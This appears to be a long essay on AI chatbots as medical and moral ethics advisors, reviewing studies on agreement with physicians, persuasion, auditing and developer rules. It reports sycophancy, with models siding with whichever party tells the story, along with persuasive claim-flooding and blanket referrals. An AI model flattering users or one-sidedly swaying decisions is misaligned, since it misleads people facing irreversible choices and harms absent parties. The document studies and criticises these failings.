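Sokol's results are impressive, and he already recommends ChatGPT to clinicians as one source of help, alongside colleagues and ethics committees. A doctor might ask it whether to accept an expensive gift from a junior colleague. However, four professors of medical ethics set the correct answers, and Sokol dropped a scenario about a celebrity patient because they disagreed on the worst response. Dropping disputed scenarios is reasonable in a scored test, but it removes questions that divide experts. The HEC-C exam probably leaves out such questions too.

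Desai and colleagues quote a sample question, similar to those they used, about a man dying of pancreatic cancer who will need a ventilator within hours. His wife says he recently told her he would never want one, but his daughter insists on one. The dispute resembles the one over Mrs. Hale, but the man's wishes were clear and recent, so examiners can defend a single answer.

In the study by Mugu and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 initially matched the physicians no more often than chance. In one case, a teacher had brought a nine-year-old girl to the hospital with a broken elbow that needed non-emergency surgery. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in the girl's best interest. The researchers then reworded the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because her guardians had to consent.

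With the new wording, the researchers told the model what to look for, but someone who already knew to ask about consent would have less need for advice. The researchers also kept changing the prompts until the model's answers stopped getting closer to the physicians' answers on the same 44 cases, so the improvement might not carry over to new cases.

The lowest risk rates that Xu and colleagues report are uncertain because another language model scored the answers. The scoring model misjudged the safety of roughly one answer in ten, which is higher than the rate of unsafe answers from the two best models. Some failures were clear without a scorer. For example, when an infertile couple wanted to use sperm from the wife's brother, one of the best-performing models approved the plan and encouraged the couple, even though it would have made a brother and sister the child's genetic parents.

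Xu and colleagues also say that all eight models were poor at citing rules and expressing empathy, but their figures support this only for empathy. The larger DeepSeek-R1 cited a relevant rule or principle in 736 of its 906 answers, while the other models' counts ranged from 7 to 311. This difference matters because a family could check a cited rule.

A model can also answer a familiar question instead of the one it was asked. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) changed details in well-known puzzles and ethics cases, then ran each question ten times on seven models. Mind Matters (2025) quotes their finding that models often gave the "expected" answer and missed the change. For example, a model trained on many cases of parents refusing a transfusion might argue against a refusal even when the parents have agreed to the transfusion.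 Human experts can make this mistake too, but a consultant who talks to the parents would soon learn that they had agreed.

Sometimes the expert answer used to judge the models is itself doubtful. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a comparison of five models (ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Microsoft Copilot, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with one ethicist, Kenneth Goodman. One scenario concerned withdrawing care from a patient who had neither capacity nor a designated surrogate. The models suggested turning to the ethics committee or the patient's physicians, among other options. Goodman said that only a surrogate could decide, and that hospitals usually have to look for one among relatives and friends. He was right that they should look first. But if nobody can be found, ASBH accepts a committee's ruling, and some states' laws give committees a role, so the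 models' answer was incomplete but not simply wrong.

### Questions that divide physicians

Consultants most often help with questions that have no agreed answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a test called ValuePrism from 50 such questions, each with two medically reasonable options that favor different principles. One is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which could prevent harm but would override the patient's autonomy.

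A language model drafted the cases from published cases, and physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60. Twenty-five American physicians chose an option in each of the remaining 50 cases. Twelve language models did the same ten times per case, acting as an experienced physician advising a patient. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Mistral Large and Ernie 4.5.

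The researchers measured agreement among the physicians with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The physicians' kappa was 0.244. If both options were equally popular overall, this would mean that two physicians agreed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

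A second measure, decision entropy, describes how evenly a set of answers is split between two options. If a share *p* of the answers favors one option, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Ten identical answers give 0, a 9–1 split gives 0.47, and a 5–5 split gives 1. The median entropy among the physicians was 0.855, equivalent to an 18–7 split. For 11 of the 12 models, the median was 0, so they gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. They were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

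This contrast is less damaging to the models than it looks, because each physician answered only once. The physicians' entropy therefore measures disagreement among 25 people, while a model's entropy measures how often one model changes its answer. A physician who faced the same case ten times would probably be fairly consistent too. A consistent model also has the benefit of giving two families with the same problem the same advice, but a family can't tell from its steady answers that physicians are divided.

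The models responded to the values in a case, not just to particular words. When the researchers reworded the parts of a case that concerned values, three of the models changed their answers less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they saw the original case again. When the researchers reversed the values, the answers changed 23% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model and physician gave to the four principles. They marked whether each option promoted a principle (+1), violated it (−1) or did neither (0), and subtracted one option's marks from the other's. They then looked for four weights that best explained the choices:

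log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*ₐ*d*ₐ + *w*ᵦ*d*ᵦ + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ + *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Each *d* is the difference between the options on one principle (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence or justice), and each *w* is that principle's weight. A large weight for autonomy means that someone tended to choose the option that served autonomy, even when other principles favored the alternative. The researchers converted the weights into shares that total 100%.

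Eight of the models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large closest to the physicians as a group. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, were further from the group than 95% of the physicians were. They gave autonomy a share of only 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

These shares depend on the marks, which are themselves moral judgments. When eight physicians marked the cases again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. The new marks changed the most important principle for six of the 12 models, but changed the ranking of models by their distance from the physicians much less. The finding that GPT-5.2 differed from this group of physicians is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how little weight it gave autonomy. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic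 hospitals, and may not represent American medicine.

The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. But a family normally consults one chatbot, and a popular chatbot could give thousands of families advice with the same leaning. A hospital with several consultants on call exposes its patients to a variety of views, even if each family hears only some of them.

### Whether chatbots give an opinion

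Most of the ValuePrism tests required the models to choose between two options. In a version that allowed them to decline, about 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two. In the main test, the models' explanations mentioned an average of about 86% of the principles at stake on each side, so they usually acknowledged the case against their advice. Such advice resembles directive counsel more than ethics facilitation, though the prompt cast the models as physicians and offered only two options.

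Chatbots were more reserved in other tests. Meier reports that commercial chatbots often list arguments without taking a side, because companies restrict what they say. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes how the bioethicist Craig Klugman gave Google's Gemini several cases in 2024. It recommended an ethics consultation in every case, and its answers became less definite as he added detail. The ValuePrism study included Google's later Gemini 3 Pro, but both the models and the instructions had changed by then, and either change could explain the different results. Whether a chatbot facilitates or directs seems to depend partly on how someone asks.

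### Whether models agree with one another

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that someone who asks a second chatbot for clinical ethics advice would often get the same answer. The researchers gave 60 yes-or-no dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, three times each. Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time on average, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.55.

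Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model that answered yes only 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the others. All five models agreed on 32 of the 59 cases they all answered, and Llama alone disagreed on another 13. So the four larger models were unanimous on 45 cases, or about three-quarters.

Agreement among models doesn't show that their answer is right, and Mitsuyama and colleagues didn't define correct answers. Models can also agree for different reasons. The researchers compared the explanations for seven cases in which every model had said no, and in two of them found materially different reasons, which a family that asked only for a verdict would miss.

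*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024) found that three models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, compared with 55.9% for physicians. But the models had written the questions. If models learn from much of the same text, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views separately. A second chatbot may catch a careless mistake in the first one's answer, but it may have learned the same bias.

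### How people rate the advice

People often like moral advice from AI. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

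*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) compares GPT-4 with the same column and reports a closer result. Raters found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI advice.

Such ratings show that a model can write advice that strangers find convincing, but convincing advice is not necessarily good. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that studies like these call for some skepticism because the column's questions are difficult. Raters may also respond more to style than to substance, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier experiment in which people compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates.

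The raters also didn't have to act on the advice and live with the results, as Mrs. Hale's daughter would. They could enjoy a wise reply and forget it, like someone reading an advice column in a newspaper.

### What a written case leaves out

Nearly all of these tests start after someone has done the consultant's hardest work, which is gathering the facts, deciding which ones matter and wording the question. The cases that Mitsuyama and colleagues used had a median length of 18 words, and the researchers say these cases don't reproduce the complexity of a real consultation. ValuePrism's cases are fuller, but they state what the patient or surrogate wants and rule out any obvious third option. Researchers need this control to compare answers, but it excludes cases like Mrs. Hale's, in which nobody knows what the patient wanted and the consultant helped most by finding a third option.

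A chatbot would get its facts from whoever was typing, as in a curbside consultation. The night nurse assumed the daughter was the surrogate, so even a model that knew the law perfectly could have given her bad advice. A good adviser would ask whether Mrs. Hale had other children. A perfect score on written cases with accurate facts doesn't show how well a model would handle mistaken ones. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs the ethics center at a hospital in Washington, told Kusterbeck that talking to patients, their representatives and staff often resolves disagreements that seemed entrenched, or turns up facts that change the answer.

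None of these studies tests a consultation with several parties, so they can't show how well current AI systems would handle one. Researchers could test this with actors playing the nurse, the physician and Mrs. Hale's two children. Each actor would know something that the others didn't, and would reveal it only if asked. An AI system and a group of experienced consultants would each interview the actors separately, run a meeting and write a note. Reviewers who didn't know which notes came from the AI could score them with the VA's quality tool. They could also count how many hidden facts each note contained, and check whether it treated the son as an equal surrogate.

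## Which rules about giving advice carry over to AI

Many people already ask chatbots for moral advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Some of the reasons behind the conduct rules of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) apply to any adviser, but others depend on the hospital setting. ASBH wrote the rules for consultants who can read a patient's record, visit her and phone her relatives, while a chatbot usually has only what one person types.

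### Listing the acceptable options

A hospital ethics consultant explains the acceptable options and recommends one only if the others are indefensible. The main reasons are that thoughtful people disagree and the decision belongs to someone else. Both reasons apply to an AI moral advisor. Models also differ in their leanings, as the ValuePrism test showed, and a user who gets only a verdict can't tell that another model might have advised the opposite.

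Hospital ethics consultants use law, hospital policy and professional codes to determine which options are acceptable, but most everyday moral questions have no such source of limits. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother money for a third time, no statute or code determines which answers are unacceptable.

An AI developer could try several substitutes. The law rules out crimes, but almost everything the woman might do is legal. Public opinion covers more of her choices. Researchers often take it from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, but those readers are one online community with its own customs. A developer could also write its own rules, as a hospital writes policy, though then a private company sets moral limits for millions of people who may never read them. Or it could start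 from the user's own values, as in Rasmussen's account of ethics expertise. The answer may then depend on whether the woman cares most about staying close to her brother or about her children's savings. This approach respects her views, but it doesn't protect anyone if those views are bad.

The rule can still carry over in a weaker form. The adviser can reject the few options that almost every moral tradition rejects, such as threatening the brother. For the other options, it can explain which values favor each one and leave the choice to her. It should also tell her whether a limit comes from the law, the company's policy or the model's own judgment, so that she can look up the law or question the judgment.

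People with the same problem should also hear about the same options. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found in *Curbside Chatbots* that AI models often give different options depending on who is asking. They wrote 19 mental health cases, each in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative and the patient, and gave them to 41 models. When asked simply what they would recommend in a case of binge eating, the models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug American regulators have approved for the disorder, in 92% of replies to the clinician but only 36% of replies to the relative and 18% of replies to the patient.

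The clinician's version always named the diagnosis in these cases, while the other versions often only described symptoms, which could explain part of the gap. But when the patient asked specifically about medication, 79% of replies recommended the drug, so the patient's description must usually have been enough to support that recommendation. The audit covered treatment, not moral dilemmas, but a son facing a moral dilemma also can't choose an option he never hears about.

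### Saying who may decide

Ethics consultants say who has the right to decide because people who disagree about what to do can often agree on who has that right. Saying so also protects patients from relatives and staff who would like to decide for them. Both reasons apply equally outside hospitals. A man who asks a chatbot how to get his father into a nursing home may first need to hear that his father, who is frail but clear-headed, can refuse.

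To follow this rule, the adviser has to ask about things users may not think to mention: where they live, whether the person concerned can decide, whether that person has appointed an agent, and who else has equal standing. Outside medicine, there is often no official ranking of who decides. If three sisters own a house together and disagree about selling it to a cousin, the adviser should tell the sister who asks that the choice isn't hers alone.

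### Influence

ASBH warns consultants against undue influence, partly because sick people and their families may defer to a hospital official. A chatbot has no such position, but it can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In one, AI systems instructed to persuade moved people's opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win bonuses. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

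The AI systems in the opinion experiments persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over them disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. ASBH's line between educating people and unduly influencing them is therefore harder to draw, because an adviser that gives someone a great many facts favoring one side is doing both.

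An adviser doesn't have to try to persuade anyone, so these results probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. The effect on opinions also faded, from about 13 percentage points to 2 five to ten months later. But that doesn't help much when someone makes a decision only once. Mrs. Hale's son couldn't reverse the decision if he changed his mind ten months after the doctors withdrew her ventilator.

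The rule therefore carries over, but AI needs a stricter version. ASBH relies heavily on consultants to notice their own values, and nobody can count on a model to do this. Developers could instead set measurable requirements, such as short replies and the best argument against any option the model favors. The model could also ask whether the user wants an opinion before offering one. To test for undue influence, researchers could have people discuss the same dilemma with different models and see whether their choices depend on the model.

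### One person's account

An ethics consultant can check a requester's account with everyone affected, but a chatbot can't contact those people. Models also tend to give answers that favor the user's side, which researchers call sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a nonsycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its replies more highly.

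The experiment compared the two chatbots only with each other, so it can't show how much of the difference came from one chatbot's flattery and how much from the other's criticism. In the 2025 preprint of their article, Cheng and colleagues also reported that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective.

A more direct test is to give a model both sides of the same dispute. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) did this with 1,000 Reddit disputes. One version came from a writer whom readers had judged not to be in the wrong, and the other told the story from the opposing party's point of view. The model could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong. They tested four models, both in their consumer apps and through the programming interface (API) that software developers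 use.

| Model | Cleared both parties, consumer app | Cleared both parties, API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Many of these answers probably reflect who was telling the story, though clearing both people can be fair, since sometimes neither is at fault, and Reddit's readers may have been too harsh. Klem and Peters put each dispute to each app three times, and the results were fairly stable. In 91% of cases, the app cleared both parties either every time or never. The differences between apps and APIs also matter for research, because most of the public never uses APIs, yet Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had relied mainly on them.

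Mrs. Hale's son and daughter could each consult the same app and return to her bedside believing that an impartial adviser agreed with them.

Developers can reduce this bias. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models took more agreeable or noncommittal positions when replying to a user than when they evaluated the same actions independently. A chatbot might therefore do better if it first assessed the user's story as if it were about strangers. Training can also help, but it may make models too critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents one training method, tracks how often this happens as well as how often models flatter. Even a perfectly impartial model would still lack any facts the son left out.

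The rule about curbside consultations is especially important for AI. Consultants generally decline these requests, but a chatbot that did the same would have to turn away nearly everyone. It can instead follow ASBH's advice for consultants who feel they must answer, and make clear that its answer depends on the facts as presented.

To advise well, a chatbot has to say which facts would change its answer. Telling a son "This may be wrong if your sister remembers the remark differently" is more useful than a standard warning that AI makes mistakes. The chatbot could also ask the user to tell the story as the other person would, but the son can give only the reasons he thinks his sister has, so it would be better to invite her to add her own account.

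### Referring people elsewhere

ASBH's reasons for referring some questions elsewhere apply only partly to AI. A chatbot's time isn't scarce, and it may know a good deal about surrogacy law and strokes, but it can't examine Mrs. Hale or represent her son in court. Keeping its role clear is harder, because a general chatbot may explain a drug, interpret a statute and give a moral opinion in one conversation, all in the same confident tone. It should tell users when it moves from facts to moral judgment.

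Models already refer people to professionals, but not very selectively. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 95% of replies to relatives and patients recommended consulting a professional, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. When almost every reply includes this advice, users learn little from it about whether their own problem needs a professional. A consultant sends a particular question to a particular office. A good referral would send Mrs. Hale's son to the neurologist for the prognosis and to a lawyer if his legal standing is unclear. He would also learn from it that he can request an ethics consultation himself.

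### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, have published documents on how their models should behave, and both take an approach similar to ethics facilitation on controversial public questions. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that models present balanced perspectives without advocating one. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, models should represent significant viewpoints fairly "without imposing an editorial stance" under the February 2025 version.

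Mrs. Hale's children need to decide what to do about their mother, not debate public policy. For practical decisions like theirs, Anthropic puts more emphasis on good judgment. In *Claude’s new constitution*, it says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when Claude is morally uncertain. In a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic puts ethical practice ahead of theorizing and hopes for conduct that people from many ethical traditions would recognize as sensible. This resembles Aristotle's practical wisdom more than a list of options, but it doesn't settle whether a wise adviser would tell the son what to do.

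OpenAI is warier of moral authority. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is reasonable, but a model already makes some moral judgments when it tells someone which ways of treating a sister are acceptable.

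Several of OpenAI's rules, which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, are similar to ASBH's. Models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, which covers much of what a conditional answer requires. They should also provide information without giving regulated advice, and they shouldn't be sycophantic. But when Klem and Peters ran their test more than a year after that version came out, ChatGPT's app still cleared both parties in 45% of disputes. Hospitals often fall short of their profession's standards too. A published rule shows what a developer is aiming for but doesn't guarantee that its models will follow it. The rule also may not cover every product, since Anthropic says that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the constitution.

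### What the directive and deliberative views would want from AI

Supporters of directive counsel could argue that sycophancy strengthens their case, because a chatbot that lists options may leave a self-serving story unchallenged, while one that tells the user to apologize might do some good. Two other experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this. Participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read a reply that agreed with that judgment were more willing to make amends than those who read a sycophantic one.

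On this view, an AI moral advisor should say what it thinks is best and give its reasons and the best counterargument, as Frush and Curlin want consultants to do. The weakness is that the researchers chose disputes readers had already judged. A chatbot normally has to judge from one person's story, and a confident recommendation could be persuasive and wrong.

Supporters of deliberation prefer AI that helps users reason for themselves. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, call an AI in this role a "moral midwife", after the Socratic idea behind moral case deliberation. They gave five models four personas: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counselor, and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three. Each persona discussed six dilemmas, such as whether to keep a friend's confession secret. The researchers scored the replies from 1 to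 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy and willingness to challenge the user.

Wu and colleagues rank the virtue exemplar first, but this depends on how they calculate the final score. They multiply each persona's average by a "balance score", which has the same effect as subtracting the spread (the standard deviation) of its six scores:

final score = average × (1 − spread ÷ average) = average − spread

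The Socratic questioner had the highest average score, 5.95 compared with 5.64 for the virtue exemplar, but it lost because its scores were less even. That is an odd reason to mark down a persona designed to specialize in questioning. No real users took part, so the study can't show that anyone learned to reason better.

A chatbot talking with one user also lacks the colleagues who bring other perspectives to a moral case deliberation. It might be more useful facilitating a conversation that includes both of Mrs. Hale's children.

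### When the son asks alone

Suppose Mrs. Hale's son describes the case to a chatbot on the twelfth night, before the hospital's consultant has called him. He writes that his mother always said she never wanted to live like this, and that his sister can't let go. He asks how to get the doctors to stop the ventilator. He doesn't mention that his mother was talking about an aunt's nursing home, or that his sister understood the remark differently.

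A chatbot that followed the hospital rules would ask the son what his mother said, when she said it and who else was there. It would explain that, depending on state law, his sister may have an equal say, so he may not be able to decide alone. It would also say that either stopping or continuing treatment could be acceptable, depending on what their mother would have wanted, and suggest that he call the ethics service.

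A directive chatbot that took his story at face value would probably advise stopping life support. If his sister had written first, saying that their mother was a fighter and that he was giving up on her, the same chatbot might have advised continuing it. A more careful chatbot would ask the same questions as the facilitator and save its firmest advice for the son's own conduct, because his account is a better basis for advice about his behavior than about his mother's life support. For example, it could urge him to ask his sister what she thinks their mother meant, and to stop telling the staff that his sister can't let go. If he wanted an opinion on the ventilator, the chatbot could say that it would lean toward stopping if his mother had clearly been talking about life on machines, but that it can't tell whether she was.

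A deliberative chatbot would ask which moment troubled him most, what he would lose with each choice, and how his sister would tell the story. He might then remember that the remark was about a nursing home, or realize that he is partly dreading more weeks at the bedside. But questions about his values wouldn't correct a mistaken belief that he can decide without his sister, so the chatbot would have to explain the law instead.

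## Which rules about who may advise carry over to AI

Mrs. Hale's son can find out the ethics consultant's name, training and employer, and he can complain to the hospital if she treats him badly. He can learn much less about the source of a chatbot's advice. Hospitals try to make their advisers trustworthy by checking competence, limiting conflicts of interest, letting anyone involved request a consultation, keeping a record, naming a person who answers for the advice, and bringing in people with different viewpoints. Many hospitals do some of this badly, so it would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that few ethics services meet. But AI changes how well each safeguard works.

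### A portfolio review for a model

An AI moral advisor needs proof of competence as much as a consultant does, but in a different form. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). They worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they also point out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. Competence matters because no test covers every case, and a model that only imitates good answers may fail in an unfamiliar one.

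ASBH's portfolio method, which had raters review a consultant's past cases, could be adapted for a model:

1. Examiners write a few hundred cases and keep them secret, so that developers can't train the model on them.
2. In some of the cases, actors play the patient's relatives and staff.
3. The model handles each case several times, with one detail changed each time.
4. Ethicists score how the model worded the question, which facts it gathered, which options it offered and how it justified them.

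This examination would be fairer than the human version in one respect, because the examiners would choose the cases. They could also repeat a case, which wouldn't be a fresh test for a human consultant who remembered it. In Mrs. Hale's case, the advice should stay the same if they changed the daughter's job, but it should change if they replaced the remark about the nursing home with a signed refusal of ventilators.

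Early results with such changes are mixed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that irrelevant details changed how many moral considerations eight models listed, but hardly changed what those considerations were. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made models' verdicts only a little more stable. Both results could be right, since a model can identify the same considerations every time but weigh them differently.

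The examiners would also need a standard for good reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing tests mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues instead compare how models and ethicists identify and weigh the considerations in a case. That is closer to a portfolio review, but ethicists disagree about how to weigh those considerations. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks good reference data on how moral norms apply to particular situations. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that rival tests use different definitions of competence and lead to different conclusions about what models can do. An approval should therefore state what the examiners tested. A model might qualify to explain who may decide for a patient but not to recommend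 withdrawing a ventilator.

Labor is less of an obstacle with a model than it was with thousands of consultants. If two ethicists each spent an hour on every one of 300 cases from the model, the total would be 600 hours.

Developers may still want to use another model as the grader. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI graders in health care, describes a study in which five models judged answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched clinicians' ratings 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fit the scientific consensus, but 48.6% of the time on empathy. People should therefore judge how the advisor spoke to a grieving daughter, though a model could check whether a cited law exists.

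### Why approval has to expire

A consultant's HEC-C credential lasts five years, which is far too long for a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A company can change a model's behavior without replacing the model, by editing its instructions, adjusting a filter or giving it a memory. Klem and Peters found large differences between the app and API versions of the same models, so approving one version shows little about the other.

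Approval should therefore apply to a particular model with particular settings, and lapse when either changes. After a small change, the examiners could rerun the secret cases automatically and have ethicists read only the answers that differed. A new model would need the full review.

Someone in the hospital also has to notice when an approval lapses. In *AI Ethics 2.0*, Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want hospitals to set up standing bodies that can suspend or withdraw an AI system. They report that only 18% of health systems have an organization-wide strategy for governing AI.

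### Independence from the developer

A developer's relationship to its model is roughly like a hospital's to its ethics consultant, since the developer pays for the model, sets its rules and can replace it. The developer has no stake in whether Mrs. Hale's bed becomes free, so a chatbot may lack the bias toward freeing it that her children would suspect in the consultant. But a developer benefits when people like the advice and come back, and people tend to rate flattering advice highly. The developer would also have a direct conflict of interest if one of its employees asked the chatbot whether to report the company to a regulator.

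The bigger difference is scale. A hospital that pressures its consultant affects its own patients, while a developer can change the advice millions of people get by rewriting a few instructions, and users would have no way to tell. ASBH's code relies on consultants to refuse to approve practices they think are wrong. A consultant can refuse or resign, but a developer can retrain a model that refuses, so this safeguard fails unless someone outside the company can check the model.

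Outside auditing of AI companies is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 it was voluntary and usually covered only a single point in time. Most assessors had no more access than ordinary users, and some depended on money from the companies they assessed. They mainly studied models' capabilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deceiving people.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the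 auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

None of the reported commitments mentions moral advice. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. It also calls for companies to monitor "alignment". An auditor could stretch that term to cover bad moral advice, but isn't required to.

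Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that includes emotional dependence on AI and the encouragement of self-harm. It might still not cover a chatbot that turns a brother against his sister, because it focuses on more serious harms. But they also want auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety policies. If developers counted their published rules against flattery among those policies, an auditor could give a model both sides of the same dispute and report how often it agreed with each.

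Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules against this, a body to supervise auditors, and research into other ways of paying them. They estimate that even a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Most small hospitals could not afford that, so they would have to rely on audits that others commission.

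### Access, especially where there is no ethics service

Open access to ethics consultation carries over to AI almost unchanged. Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot for advice at any hour. The attending physician can't veto the request, and a nurse who fears retaliation can ask without her colleagues knowing. But the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities also says consultants should notify the patient or surrogate and invite them to take part, and someone who asks a chatbot privately leaves them out.

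The benefit could be greatest in small hospitals with no ethics service, as Stroud and Sharp suggest. If Mrs. Hale were in one, the alternative to a chatbot might be a manager who had never handled such a case, or nobody. A chatbot that told the night nurse to ask about other children could prevent a serious mistake.

Staff with no ethics training are the least able to spot bad advice. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite a review in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's flawed advice in 6% of cases. Small hospitals can also bring in an ethicist by video, which ethicists have described since at least 2009. Hospitals could sensibly use AI to explain the rules and prepare the questions, and call the ethicist when people disagree or the decision is irreversible. The benefit of AI to hospitals with no ethics service does not justify closing an existing service to save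 money.

### A record of the reasons

A chatbot can keep a complete transcript, which would give a reviewer more detail than an ethics consultant's note. But the transcript usually stays with the user and the company, so a patient's daughter would never see what her brother typed. For the rule on documenting advice to carry over to AI, hospital staff who consult an AI about a patient should put the question, the answer and the model's version in the patient's record.

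A record of reasons is less useful if the reasons don't explain the advice. Byrnes and Robinson (2025) raise this as one of their two objections to AI ethics consultants in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*. They are thinking mainly of programs like METHAD, which learn from cases that ethicists have labeled.

Their example is a 17-year-old who had taken HIV drugs all his life and began to refuse them in the hospital. His refusal distressed the nurses, but so did the idea of forcing the drugs on him. An ethicist explained that staff may sometimes force a single lifesaving dose on a patient, but this patient would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, and they could help him in the long run only if he cooperated. The nurses could then explain the decision to his family and their colleagues.

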